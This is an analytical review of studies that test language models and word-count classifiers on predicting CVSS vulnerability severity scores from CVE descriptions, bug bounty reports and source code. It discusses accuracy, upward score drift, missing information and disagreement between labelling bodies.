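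A model might still recognise an old description without its identifier. To check for this, Sanvito and colleagues looked separately at entries scored after their models' training data ended, and found similar accuracy, so recall of individual entries probably explains little of the results.

Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that scoring depends on "contextual reasoning rather than surface-pattern memorization", partly because the models do worse when a description lacks important details. That drop in accuracy is not evidence of reasoning, because a classifier that only counts words also does worse with less information. Dixit and colleagues divided their test entries into four groups by length. Their word-counting classifier, a TF-IDF baseline, chose the right severity label for 59.7% of the shortest descriptions and 70.6% of the longest. Their fine-tuned language model went from 61.7%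 to 73.9%.

Their other reason comes from asking GPT-4o, "Why did you misclassify this CVE description?" for a small sample of errors. This wording presupposes a mistake and so invites a plausible excuse, and models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. Some of the replies also count against the researchers' conclusion. They attribute errors to overgeneralising from similar past examples, and to assuming from vague phrases such as "arguments can be provided" that an attack is easy and needs no privileges. If we take these replies at face value, they describe reliance on surface proxies, which a model can learn without memorising entries.

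Jafarikhah and colleagues also report no strong correlation between description length and accuracy. This does not show whether longer descriptions get higher scores, because a model could score long descriptions too high and short ones too low and be equally accurate on both. Dixit and colleagues' results by length have the same limitation, but they show accuracy rising with length and then levelling off. A correlation coefficient can understate this pattern because it measures how well a straight line fits.

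### How far word counts go

Sanvito and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, CTIBench (2024), which tested ChatGPT and Llama 3 zero-shot on predicting the CVSS vectors of 1,000 entries. It did not compare the models with classifiers trained on labelled entries. *On Using LLMs for Vulnerability Classification* (Talibzade, Drago and Bergadano, 2025) reproduced and extended a benchmark built on CVE entries, comparing TF-IDF classifiers, classifiers based on language-model embeddings, and direct prompting with the benchmark's own prompts. TF-IDF performed best, with 74% accuracy on the classification task.

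Talibzade and colleagues attribute this to the "heavily schematic texts" of CVE entries, in which keywords already determine a vulnerability's main characteristics. However, the TF-IDF classifiers had learned from labelled entries, while the prompted models had only generic instructions.

Dixit and colleagues compared predictions based on word counts with those of a language model trained on the same labels. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on entries from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 entries from 2024. Splitting the data by year makes it less likely that the training data contains near-copies of test descriptions. The reference labels came from the NVD.

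| | Correct severity label | All eight judgements correct | Average error in score | Share of entries scored 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF baseline | 67.1% | 44.1% | 0.94 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini | 69.9% | 48.8% | 0.85 | 20.0% |
| NVD | | | | 10.5% |

Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 48.6% of entries. Counting words raises accuracy by 18.5 points, and the language model adds another 2.8 (95% interval 2.4 to 3.1). The language model's gain is small but real, and it tends to be larger on judgements that depend less on keywords, such as Privileges Required.

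Dixit and colleagues' own figures show a large overlap between the two systems' errors, although they write that the systems err on mostly different entries. The fine-tuned model chose the wrong label for 30.1% of entries, and the TF-IDF baseline was also wrong on four fifths of those, or 24.2% of all entries. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 10%. The two systems may have learned the same associations between words and labels, but they would also fail together wherever the description lacks the deciding fact or the NVD's label is questionable.

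### How a flaw type stands in for a score

An older system shows that the name of a flaw can supply much of a vector. Shahid and Debar (2021), in *CVSS-BERT*, trained eight classifiers, one for each CVSS judgement, on entries from 2018 to 2020. They measured which words each prediction was most sensitive to. The abbreviation "xss", for cross-site scripting, was among the words most often associated with particular values for seven of the eight judgements: a network attack, low complexity, required user interaction, changed Scope, low confidentiality impact, low integrity impact and no availability impact.

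Only Privileges Required is missing. With those seven values, the formula gives 6.1 if the attacker needs no account, 5.4 if they need an ordinary account and 4.8 if they need an administrator's, and all three scores are Medium. A classifier that has learned the usual vector for cross-site scripting can therefore choose a severity label without using anything else in the description.

Shahid and Debar took the influential words as a sign that their classifiers' decisions matched expert reasoning. Many of the words are relevant, such as "unauthenticated" for attacks that need no privileges and "usb" for physical attacks. But the lists also include "cisco" for attacks from an adjacent network, "windows" for local attacks and "oracle" for attacks that need high privileges. Like the hospital token in the X-ray example, these names may help predict the labels on the usual data, but they do not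 determine what access an attacker needs.

Language models' embeddings also seem to reflect flaw type and product more than severity. Talibzade, Bergadano and Drago, in *On LLM Embeddings for Vulnerability Management*, grouped 4,710 descriptions by the similarity of their Llama 3.2 embeddings. Some groups consisted almost entirely of one flaw type, such as SQL injection, and others of one product. They found hardly any groups whose descriptions shared a severity level. This is only indirect evidence, since a model can use information that does not show up in such groups.

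In one of the errors that Dixit and colleagues examined, the fine-tuned model overrated a flaw that was milder than its type suggests. The description of CVE-2024-0257 reports a "heap-based buffer overflow" in the robot-programming software RoboDK and adds that the resulting memory corruption "may crash the application". The NVD scored it 3.3 (Low), but the model predicted 7.8 (High) because it chose high values for all three impacts. Those values would fit an overflow that lets an attacker run code, but this description mentions only a crash. The word-count classifiers also predicted high confidentiality and integrity impact.

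This kind of error can occur even when nothing in the description sounds especially dangerous. In CVE-2024-10214, the chat software Mattermost creates two login sessions when it should create one. The NVD scored this vulnerability 3.5, but the model classified it as an authentication flaw and predicted 9.8.

Learned associations can also lower the score. The description of CVE-2024-0321 reads "Stack-based Buffer Overflow in GitHub repository gpac/gpac prior to 2.3-DEV," which gives no evidence of whether the attack is local or over a network, or whether it requires user interaction. Both systems predicted a local attack that requires user interaction, while the NVD labels it a network attack that requires none.

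Guessing from the flaw type is a failure when the text contains a fact that should override the guess, as the RoboDK description arguably does. Even there, the label is disputable, because CVSS scoring assumes a reasonable worst case and memory corruption can have worse effects than a crash.

The excess of 9.8s may have an even simpler cause. In the 2024 NVD data, the most common value for each judgement is Network, Low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, Unchanged Scope, and High for all three impacts. Together, these values give a score of 9.8. A system that picks the most likely value for each judgement separately will therefore tend to give Critical scores when its predictions are uncertain, although only 13.2% of entries are Critical. The fine-tuned model overused all eight values except "no user interaction". For example, it assigned "no privileges" to 60.1% of entries,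 compared with 50.4% in the NVD.

### Calculating the score from predicted parts

A model can write a severity label directly, or it can predict the eight judgements from which the CVSS formula calculates severity. Before fine-tuning, Phi-3.5-mini did both very inconsistently. Dixit and colleagues asked it, zero-shot, for a vector, a score and a label for each of 2,000 entries. The score matched the vector in only 3.4% of cases, and the label matched the score in only 37.0%.

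The written labels were far too severe: 62.4% were Critical, compared with 13.3% in the NVD. The vectors in the same answers gave a calculated label of Critical for only 3.4% of entries, which is far too few. Much of the excess severity therefore arose in the step from the model's judgements to its written label. Replacing the written labels with calculated ones raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, still slightly less than always answering "Medium", but the average error in the scores rose from 1.58 to 2.08 points.

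After fine-tuning, the model's written score matched the score calculated from its vector 99.8% of the time, so using the calculated score made almost no difference. Calculating the score from a vector made a large difference for the TF-IDF baseline, which otherwise predicts the label directly from the words.

| TF-IDF baseline | Label predicted directly | Label calculated from predicted vector |
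|---|---|---|
| Overall severity accuracy | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Recall for Critical | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| Share of Critical predictions that are correct | 52.1% | 45.4% |
| Recall for Medium | 77.9% | 71.3% |

The NVD rated 4,800 of the test entries Critical. Calculating the label from predicted judgements finds roughly 1,100 more of these than predicting the label directly, but it also produces about 2,000 more false alarms. A security team that fears missing a Critical flaw may accept the extra false alarms, although the system is no more accurate overall. It mainly labels more entries Critical, probably because in uncertain cases a classifier that predicts labels directly defaults to Medium, the most common label, while classifiers that predict the judgements default to the values that produce a score of 9.8, which is Critical.

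The formula ensures that the score matches the vector, but it can't correct errors in the vector. Calculating the label lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 64.0% for a random forest, another type of word-count classifier, because its individual predictions were worse.

CVE-2024-0003 shows how one misread fact can change a severity score. Its description says a "malicious user" could use a "remote administrative service" to create a privileged account on a storage system. The NVD apparently took "administrative" to mean that the attacker needs high privileges. The fine-tuned model predicted that the attacker needs none, and got the other seven judgements right. That one difference raises the exploitability part of the score from 1.235 to 3.887 and leaves the impact part at 5.873. The NVD's total is 7.2 and the model's is 9.8, each calculated correctly from its own judgements.

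When the fine-tuned model got exactly one judgement wrong, that judgement was most often Privileges Required (38% of cases). Unlike a bare "Critical" label, a predicted vector at least lets a reviewer see which judgement to check.

Sanvito and colleagues also let the models answer "don't know" when a description left a judgement open, then replaced that answer with the most severe value, as the NVD recommends when information is missing. In the version with 24 examples, GPT-4o answered "don't know" for only about 1% of judgements, and Llama 3 never did. The models almost always guessed when information was missing, and the resulting vector does not distinguish these guesses from facts in the text.

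### Descriptions that do not match the flaw

When entries have the same description but different scores, as at Microsoft, the description may be at fault. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues found inconsistent scores in 528 of 2,234 groups of NVD entries with identical descriptions. Three of these entries describe a "Remote Arbitrary Code Execution vulnerability" in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, in the same words, but their scores are 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5.

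The researchers checked the original write-ups and found that the scores fit the flaws. The flaw scored 9.8 lets a remote attacker run code, the one scored 7.5 only lets an attacker stop the service, and the one scored 5.5 requires local access. Someone had probably copied the first description into the other two entries. If a model gives all three 9.8, its two errors come from the descriptions.

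A vulnerability report may describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from one GitHub repository and found that 54 were AI-generated fakes that had still reached the NVD. A model that scores only the description can't check whether the flaw exists.

### The missing rewording test

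Jafarikhah, Marchiori, Sanvito, Dixit and their colleagues all compared predictions with reference labels. None of them reworded the descriptions while keeping the facts the same, so their results cannot show whether wording alone changes a score. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025, and current models may behave differently.

Marchiori and colleagues came closest to testing for surface proxies when they added general information about the flaw type, including its common consequences, to each prompt. The accuracy of Gemma 3, their best model, fell markedly on the three impact judgements. The flaws had not changed, so the text about typical consequences seems to have led the model to wrong answers. But the experiment added content to the prompts instead of rewording the descriptions. The researchers also did not report whether the predictions became more severe, or test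 whether neutral text of the same length had a similar effect.

The NVD already contains entries that could be used for better tests. *The Flaw Within* lists several near-identical ones for Netgear devices. One entry, for a stack-based buffer overflow "by an unauthenticated attacker", has a score of 8.8. Two others, for the same type of flaw "by an authenticated user", have scores of 6.8 and 7.2. Apart from the lists of affected devices, the descriptions differ mainly in whether the attacker has to log in.

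A model passes a sensitivity test if it lowers its score for the authenticated version, but a word-count classifier could pass too, because "unauthenticated" is such a strong keyword. A researcher could add a version that keeps the fact but removes the keyword, by describing the overflow as open to "someone who has not logged in". If the score fell more often for this version than for paraphrases that keep "unauthenticated", the model would be relying on the keyword.

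## Severity scores from long bug bounty reports

Jafarikhah and colleagues traced many scoring errors to descriptions that lack context and recommended giving models fuller material, such as working attack code. Bug bounty reports contain that material. The outside researcher who found the flaw describes it, states its impact, and gives the steps to reproduce it or a proof of concept (a small demonstration attack). The company responsible for the software then reproduces the flaw and decides how severe it is.

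Whoever writes the extra text has an interest in the severity label. Bounties usually grow with severity, and Feng and colleagues note that impact statements routinely describe what a flaw could lead to. In *When "critical" is not critical*, a blog post for the security company Fluid Attacks, Chavarría argues that a critical finding also brings a researcher attention and career advancement. The post recounts an experiment by the researcher Florian Hantke, who found a flaw in an abandoned online exam program and exploited it in minutes. Hantke could find no publicly accessible installation, but still obtained a CVE entry with a high score.

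A long report may therefore contain more emphasis as well as more facts, and a model could respond to either.

### Eight models and 240 reports

Feng and colleagues collected 4,281 public reports from two bounty platforms, Huntr and HackerOne, and set aside 240 from Huntr as a benchmark. On Huntr, the vendor and the researcher agree on a CVSS vector, and the platform publishes it with the report. The benchmark uses these vectors as reference labels, with 43 reports rated Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one None.

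The researchers tested eight models with up to four prompts. The simplest prompt asked only for a CVSS score. A second added reasoning steps: identify the flaw and its impact, make each of the eight judgements, then calculate the score. A third added one example report with its answer, and a fourth combined the example with the steps. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, so it received only the two prompts without added steps, which left 30 combinations of model and prompt.

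The researchers also fine-tuned the four smallest models and trained a TF-IDF baseline, both on the reports outside the benchmark. The table shows the share of reports that received the right severity label.

| Predictor | Plain prompt | Best of its prompts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.75% | 49.58% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.75% | 49.58% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.92% | 45.42% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.00% | 45.00% | |
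| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.08% | 43.75% | 47.08% |
| Gemma-7B | 21.25% | 42.08% | 34.17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.17% | 38.75% | 50.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.33% | 37.08% | 47.50% |
| TF-IDF baseline, predicting the score | | | 42.92% |
| Always "Medium" | | | 39.17% |

The best prompted models got 119 of the 240 labels right (49.58%), 25 more than always answering "Medium" would. Of the 30 combinations, 16 beat that constant answer and 11 beat the word counts. The 49.58% slightly overstates the best models' accuracy because it is the highest of 30 results, each uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

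Some of the worst results came largely from models failing to give a severity score at all. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused to score 70 reports, and Mistral-7B answered a different question 116 times. Adding an example to the prompt helped the small models mostly by stopping these failures, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about four points.

Another round of fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B to 56.25%, the highest figure in the study. Feng and colleagues call it an optimistic upper bound because they chose the training settings using results on the benchmark.

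A few errors were purely arithmetic. For a vector whose correct score is 10.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both answered 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a value it recalled from an "official calculator", and Llama made up a numeric weight for Scope. Calculating the score from the model's vector removes such errors, but most errors were in the judgements.

### How far the scores drift upwards

The combinations of model and prompt overestimated between 45.4% and 91.0% of the reports. A report counts as overestimated if the model's score exceeds the agreed one by any amount, even 0.1. A model whose scores were too high as often as too low would therefore overestimate nearly half of the reports, so the 45.4% figure is not, by itself, evidence of a bias toward high scores.

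The combination with the most underestimates scored 47.9% of the reports too low, so it can have scored at most 52.1% of them too high. Many of the combinations tend to score reports too high, some very strongly, but not all do.

The Low reports give stronger evidence. With an example in the prompt but no reasoning steps, no model correctly labelled more than one of the 25 Low reports. Each model used the label for at most ten of the 240 reports. Ten reports picked at random would include about one Low report on average, so the models' Low labels were no better than guesses.

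At the top of the scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 46 reports Critical, close to the true count of 43, but Qwen2.5-7B labelled only two. Seven of the eight models used High too often. A model that defaults to a score around 7.5 when uncertain would produce much of this pattern, even if no particular words in the reports affected its scores.

The word-count baselines failed differently, putting between 151 and 183 reports in Medium and never correctly identifying a Critical one. Feng and colleagues conclude that the upward drift is specific to language models. But the baselines had learned from labelled reports how common each level is, and the prompted models had not. A classifier with weak evidence tends to fall back on the most common label. Word-count baselines can also inflate scores, depending on what they have to predict. On short descriptions, Dixit and colleagues' baseline gave far too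 many scores of 9.8 when it predicted the eight judgements separately.

Feng and colleagues offer an explanation of the drift that does not involve alarming language. One plausible way to do serious harm is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely provide. A model could therefore read every sentence correctly and still score too high.

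The results for different types of flaw fit this explanation. Across all 34 prompted and fine-tuned configurations, median accuracy was 62.5% for access control flaws but only 28.6% for unrestricted file uploads, whose severity depends on what the server does with the uploaded file. Cross-site scripting was also among the five hardest types, although its name almost determines the vector in short CVE descriptions. Cross-site scripting had 69 reports, but each of the other types had only 5 to 18, so small differences between types mean little.

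### Possible harm read as actual harm

To find out why the models erred, Feng and colleagues examined in depth three randomly chosen reports and the only report with a severity of None. They compared the models' reasons for each judgement with the agreed vector, asked follow-up questions, and read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They concluded that the models confuse three pairs of things that CVSS keeps apart. The first pair is what an attacker might eventually do and what the flaw itself allows.

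In one of the random reports, a path traversal flaw lets an attacker use a crafted file path to overwrite files outside the folder the program should stay in. According to the impact statement, the attacker could, for example, plant SSH keys, which allow remote login, or a webshell, a script that runs commands through the web server. The agreed vector has no confidentiality impact because the flaw discloses no data, but every model that gave a usable rating chose High. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, overwriting files lets an attacker run code, which exposes data.

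Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the models treat phrases such as "could lead to" as evidence that the harm occurred. But a model that knows attackers often turn file overwriting into code execution could reach the same rating without the reporter's suggestion. If a researcher deleted only the sentence about SSH keys and webshells, the confidentiality rating should fall to None if the models rely on that suggestion, and stay High if they rely on their own knowledge of such attacks. Feng and colleagues did not run this test, though it would be practical for most of the benchmark because impact statements usually form a separate part of a report.

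There is also a case for the High rating. FIRST lets scorers count a reasonable outcome if they are confident the attacker can achieve it, but scorers can disagree about how many steps that outcome may take. FIRST scores its two password examples differently because only one of the attackers is known to have somewhere to use the password. Similarly, the score for the path traversal flaw depends on whether the attacker can overwrite a file that leads to a login or to running code. The reporter suggested that this was possible but did not show it.

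### Large damage read as a change of Scope

The second confusion concerns Scope, which depends on whether an attack crosses from one security authority to another, regardless of how much damage it does. Feng and colleagues tested the models on an example from FIRST's CVSS 3.0 specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. FIRST rates Scope as Unchanged because Word and the files come under the same authority, but all eight models answered Changed.

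That is a clear error, but the size of the damage may not have caused it. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the damage reaches past the application into "the security boundary of the operating system", which is an argument about where the boundary lies and could apply equally to a flaw that exposed a single file. A sensitivity test would compare a flaw that exposes one file with a flaw that exposes all of them. A model that chose Unchanged for the first and Changed for the second would be confusing the amount of damage with Scope, while one that chose Changed for both would have the wrong idea of what a security authority is.

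The correct idea of Scope is hard to apply to real reports. According to the FIRST user guide, a web application that confines its users to their own folders counts as a separate authority, so a flaw that lets them reach the operating system's files changes Scope. A flaw in Word may give an attacker the same files without changing Scope. A scorer therefore has to know how the application controls access, which a reporter may see no reason to explain.

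People also disagree about Scope, as Wunder and colleagues found with an Adobe Acrobat flaw much like the one in Word. Intruder reproduces a record for a command injection flaw in the Hestia control panel that Huntr scored 9.9 and NVD scored 8.8. The two vectors differ only on Scope, which Huntr marked as Changed.

The only other evidence for this confusion, besides the Word example, is one report about a code injection flaw. DeepSeek-R1 chose Changed, but the agreed vector has Unchanged.

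### Missing information read as the worst case

Some reporters put details behind links that no longer work, and some leave them out because they assume that the vendor knows its own product. Feng and colleagues found that the models' responses often mentioned such gaps and then gave a higher severity. GPT-4o's responses explicitly described this as being conservative.

The path traversal report describes a flaw in a library, which is code that other programs use, but does not say what calls the vulnerable function. Attack Vector depends on this. The attack works over a network if a web service passes the function data from strangers, but it requires access to the machine if only a local program calls the function. Some of the models chose the opposite value from the one in the agreed vector.

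A careful reader could correct a misreading of the text, but here the answer lies outside the report. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They regard the Scope error as a failure to apply a stated rule, the missing caller as a gap in the information, and the escalation to code execution as suggested by the narrative.

To support these explanations, they asked DeepSeek-R1 how the reports would have to change for the vendors' scores to be correct, and it proposed edits that matched the three confusions. The wording implied that the model's own score was the one that needed explaining, much like the leading question Jafarikhah and colleagues put to GPT-4o. The suggested edits are useful as hypotheses, but testing them would have required making the edits and scoring the reports again.

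### Rewriting the report in separate fields

Feng and colleagues did try one kind of edit. They designed a form that separates what long reports tend to mix together:

- The first fields cover the affected component and the authority it runs under, who controls the input, and what an attack requires beforehand.
- Two further fields separate the capability an attacker gains from the effect that the proof of concept actually produced.
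- Another quotes the consequences that the reporter claims, and the model is not supposed to score them.
- The last two list the facts that the report leaves open for each judgement and summarise the demonstration without any attack code.

A language model that had not seen the labels filled in the form for the three random reports and for one about changing an account's e-mail address. Claude Haiku 5.5, without tools, and Claude Opus 5.5, with a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, then scored both the original reports and the forms. They could mark any judgement as undetermined. Only Opus, the stronger model, had tools, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of model strength.

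The e-mail report appears to be strik3r0x1's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2022), about the e-book server Kavita, judging by its content and its two published scores. strik3r0x1 points out that the site asks for the old password before a password change but not before an e-mail change, and demonstrates this by entering a new address and getting no password prompt. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-0919 (GCVE-0-2023-0919)* (2023) reproduces both published vectors.

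| Scorer | Confidentiality | Integrity | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntr | High | High | 8.1 | High |
| NVD | None | Low | 3.5 | Low |
| Opus 5.5, original report | High | High | 6.1 | Medium |
| Opus 5.5, structured form | Low | Low | 4.2 | Medium |

On the original report, Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account. On the form, it still mentioned a possible takeover but gave it less weight.

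The change from 6.1 to 4.2 is the trial's clearest result, but it is hard to interpret. Lowering confidentiality and integrity from High to Low would alone take about 2.7 points off the score, bringing it down to 3.4 or 3.5. Since the second score was 4.2, at least one other judgement must have become more severe, so the form affected more than just the takeover inference.

An earlier version of the form had produced a score of 2.4. It included a remark that the reporter did not claim a takeover, while the later version only quoted the reporter. The remark adds no fact about the flaw, yet the two versions led to different severity bands. This comparison is the closest the study comes to an invariance test on a current model, and it suggests that the wording affected the score. However, it covers only one report, and the researchers had not planned it.

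The case also fits poorly with the idea that narratives mislead models. Strik3r0x1's text is short and calm and never mentions a takeover, so alarming language can't explain the rating. Opus 5.5 must have added the takeover from its own knowledge of how attackers use e-mail addresses. It could have done so through a shortcut from "account change without a password" to "account takeover", or through sensible reasoning about what an attacker would do next.

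The main benchmark judges scores against the Huntr label, and by that standard the 6.1 would even count as an underestimate. The person who stands to gain from a high score helps set that label, which may be why it includes the takeover.

### What the form left open

On the three library reports, both models marked Attack Vector and Privileges Required as undetermined whether they were given the form or the original. The form made both models mark more judgements as undetermined, with Haiku 5.5 going from 10 to 26 out of 32. Marking a judgement as undetermined is more honest than guessing confidently, but a security team still has to prioritize the flaw.

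The models' best estimates behind those marks were also inconsistent. Opus 5.5 assumed a network attack for the command injection report, citing FIRST's guidance on libraries, but a local attack for the code injection report. Its score for the latter fell from 9.8 on the original to 7.8 on the form, further from both Huntr's published score of 9.4 and the NVD's 9.8.

Separating claims from evidence can also make a model count too little of a flaw's impact. In the path traversal case, the proof of concept only created a file. Haiku 5.5 scored that effect at 4.0 and did not count the overwriting the flaw might allow. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the capability an attacker gains from a successful exploit, but note that CVSS does not define where that capability ends.

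Opus 5.5's score on the path traversal report fell from 9.1 to 7.5 because only the reporter's claims supported an effect on availability. Under the CVSS formula, that drop leaves exactly one High impact, which is almost certainly integrity because the flaw overwrites files. If so, Opus 5.5 avoided the confidentiality error that every older model made on the same report, but it relied on the reporter's claims about availability.

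None of these comparisons included a neutral rewrite. Turning a long narrative into a form changes nearly every sentence, and Yang and colleagues found that models change more answers when a paraphrase changes more of the text. A fair control would be an ordinary summary, written by the same model and as long as the form, with the reporter's claims still mixed in with the facts. Reporters would also fill in the form differently from a neutral model. Feng and colleagues warn that someone paid by severity would gain "a precise place to overstate".

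### When the worst case is the policy

Feng and colleagues count it as an error when a model assumes a more severe value for missing information, on the grounds that CVSS treats that information as unknown. But FIRST's official user guide tells anyone scoring a library to assume the "reasonable worst-case implementation scenario". For example, programs could reasonably give an image conversion library pictures from strangers on the internet, so the scorer should assume a network attack. The scorer should also assume the library runs with high privileges if it might. A model that makes these assumptions when scoring a library report is following the guide. However, FIRST adds that the scorer should explain the assumption, and a score alone doesn't include that explanation.

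This permission covers how people deploy and use the software, but it does not obviously extend to what an attacker does after exploiting the flaw. For that, FIRST asks scorers to be confident in the outcome. Under these rules, a scorer may assume a network attack on an image library, but may count an account takeover only if they are confident that the attacker can complete it.

The NVD goes further than FIRST. When a vendor withholds details, NVD analysts use a "worst case scenario approach", and they give a vulnerability published with no details at all a score of 10.0. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares HackerOne's judgements with NIST's own and includes an example. HackerOne rated confidentiality and integrity as Low for CVE-2025-23168, but NIST rated both as High, explaining that the entry listed "no limiting factors" for either. If a model had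 reasoned this way about a Huntr report, Feng and colleagues would have counted it as the third confusion.

Software maintainers have long objected to this policy. Chavarría describes another curl flaw, CVE-2022-42915, which curl's developers rated Medium because an attacker could exploit it only under very limited conditions. The NVD scored it 9.8. The curl project has since stopped using CVSS. Chavarría considers worst-case scoring defensible for a database that serves everyone, and objects mainly to automated tools and dashboards that then treat a cautious estimate as the severity in every company. The CVSS SIG, the working group behind CVSS, makes a similar point in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. It describes base scores as "worst-case severity" and urges organisations to adjust them for current threats and their own systems.

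Some of the overestimation in the benchmark may therefore reflect a difference in policy on missing information. The prompts did not specify which policy to follow, and the examples deliberately avoided stating CVSS rules. Running the benchmark twice, with a one-sentence instruction on how to treat missing information in one run and the opposite instruction in the other, would show how much of the overestimation depends on the policy.

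Policy cannot explain everything, since the Word example breaks an explicit rule. A cautious reading of gaps also seems unlikely to justify every miss of two or more levels. Such misses made up 41.6% of predictions in the worst configuration and 5.0% in the best.

### Labels that disagree in both directions

In the published comparisons, Huntr's labels are not consistently lower than other people's. If they were, that could explain the models' upward drift. Huntr and the NVD gave the same label to one of the four reports in the trial. The NVD's score is much lower than Huntr's for the e-mail change, slightly lower for the command injection (8.8 against 9.3) and higher for the code injection.

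The NVD and Huntr can also disagree in opposite directions on similar flaws. Intruder's *CVE 2023 3069* reproduces the scores for an "unverified password change" in the business software coreBOS, which the NVD rated 9.8 and Huntr 7.6. Huntr scored Kavita's missing password check far higher than the NVD did. The short descriptions do not show whether the flaws differed enough to justify the reversal.

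Huntr and NIST gave the same value for 119 of 160 judgements (74.4%) on 20 flaws in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev as of 07/19/2023* (2023). HackerOne and NIST agreed on 79.5% of 176 judgements in the 2026 comparison. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' study of short descriptions, GPT-5 averaged 79.0% agreement with published vectors. The samples are too different for a ranking, but a model that matched Huntr on all 160 of these judgements would still differ from NIST on about a quarter of them.

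Feng and colleagues accept that their labels are partly subjective and that some apparent errors are defensible alternatives. They say that because no benchmark records how much independent experts disagree about the same bounty reports, we can't tell how much of the error at 50% accuracy comes from the model's mistakes and how much from disagreements that no model could resolve. They propose collecting several independent vectors for each report, with reasons, and accepting any defensible one. An easier first step would be to score the same predictions against the NVD's labels wherever a benchmark report has one. If the predictions tended to be higher than both sets of labels, that would be much better evidence of upward drift than if they were higher than Huntr's alone.

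### Whether newer models make the same errors

All eight models in the main experiment are old, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. Feng and colleagues reply that accuracy did not rise with capability among the models they tested. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o, and small models came within six points of the best once the prompt included an example. They also argue that the confusions come from the reports and the CVSS rules, which a better model cannot change. They plan to test frontier models when they have funding.

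The first argument covers a narrow range of models, and their own trial weakens it, because Opus 5.5 calculated every score correctly. A current frontier model correctly answered Unchanged on the Word example, but it may have remembered the answer, since the example appears word for word in FIRST's specification. Changing the program and the files while keeping the same relation between them would test whether the model understood the rule.

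Feng and colleagues also consider whether the models had seen these public reports during training. They argue that this would raise accuracy and could not explain systematic overestimation. That is true if a model had memorized the Huntr score, but if it had memorized a higher NVD score for the same flaw, as it might have for the code injection report, the benchmark would count its answer as an overestimate.

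Their second argument is stronger for missing facts than for the other confusions. No model can learn from a report what calls a library function if the reporter never says. It would have to look at the programs that use the library. Feng and colleagues point to program analysis that can sometimes prove that an application never reaches a vulnerable function, which is the kind of evidence needed to justify a low score.

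## Severity judged with the code or the deployment in view

A model that can read a program's source code can check what calls a vulnerable function. If it can also run the program, it can test what an attack achieves instead of relying on a reporter's claims. Other facts, such as whether the program is reachable from the internet, are not in the code because they depend on where the program is installed.

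In 2026, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Each copy of the model gets a program and its source code, but no internet access. It reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to check them, and writes a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy then checks whether the flaw is "real and interesting", to filter out valid flaws that affect almost nobody.

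One flaw makes FFmpeg, a widely used video program, write outside the allocated memory when it processes a specially built video frame. A short description might call this a heap buffer overflow, the flaw type that Dixit and colleagues' model overrated in RoboDK. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, because the attacker can write only a few bytes and they thought a working attack would be hard to build. Their judgement rests on details that a model can find in the code but that a short description may leave out.

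Anthropic (2026) tracks the findings on a public dashboard, where out-of-bounds writes like this one have every label from Low to Critical. The labels do not depend on flaw type alone, although the dashboard shows one label per flaw and human reviewers may have assigned some of them.

None of this measures how much access to the code helps, because Anthropic doesn't report how the same model rates the same flaws from a description alone. Outside researchers could make that comparison, since Anthropic publishes a finding's description, technical details and ratings once its disclosure window closes, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). They could also reword the descriptions to see whether the ratings change.

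### Two different measures of agreement

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported on 198 findings that professional reviewers had checked. The reviewers assigned the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (late May 2026) reports less favourable results. The model rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities High or Critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real. They confirmed 1,094 as High or Critical, which is 68.9% of the real vulnerabilities, and rated the other 493 lower. Anthropic's figure is 62.4% because it divides by all 1,752 checked findings, which counts false alarms as well as overestimated severity against the model.

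The April figure counts exact matches, while the May figure counts findings that stayed in the top two levels. The May measure is more lenient, because a Critical finding that reviewers lowered to High still counts. Exact agreement on the May findings was therefore at most 68.9%. Chance does not explain the gap either, since the margin of error for 89% of 198 reports is only about four points.

The reviewers probably saw different kinds of findings. Anthropic sent its most severe bugs for review first, and reviewers have little reason to disagree about a flaw with a demonstrated, serious effect. The May set was almost nine times as large and may have included many more borderline cases.

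Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected to the April figure because the public did not know how often the model flagged code that was not vulnerable. The May figures partly address this by showing that about 9% of the checked findings were not real, but those figures do not cover vulnerable code that the model passed as safe.

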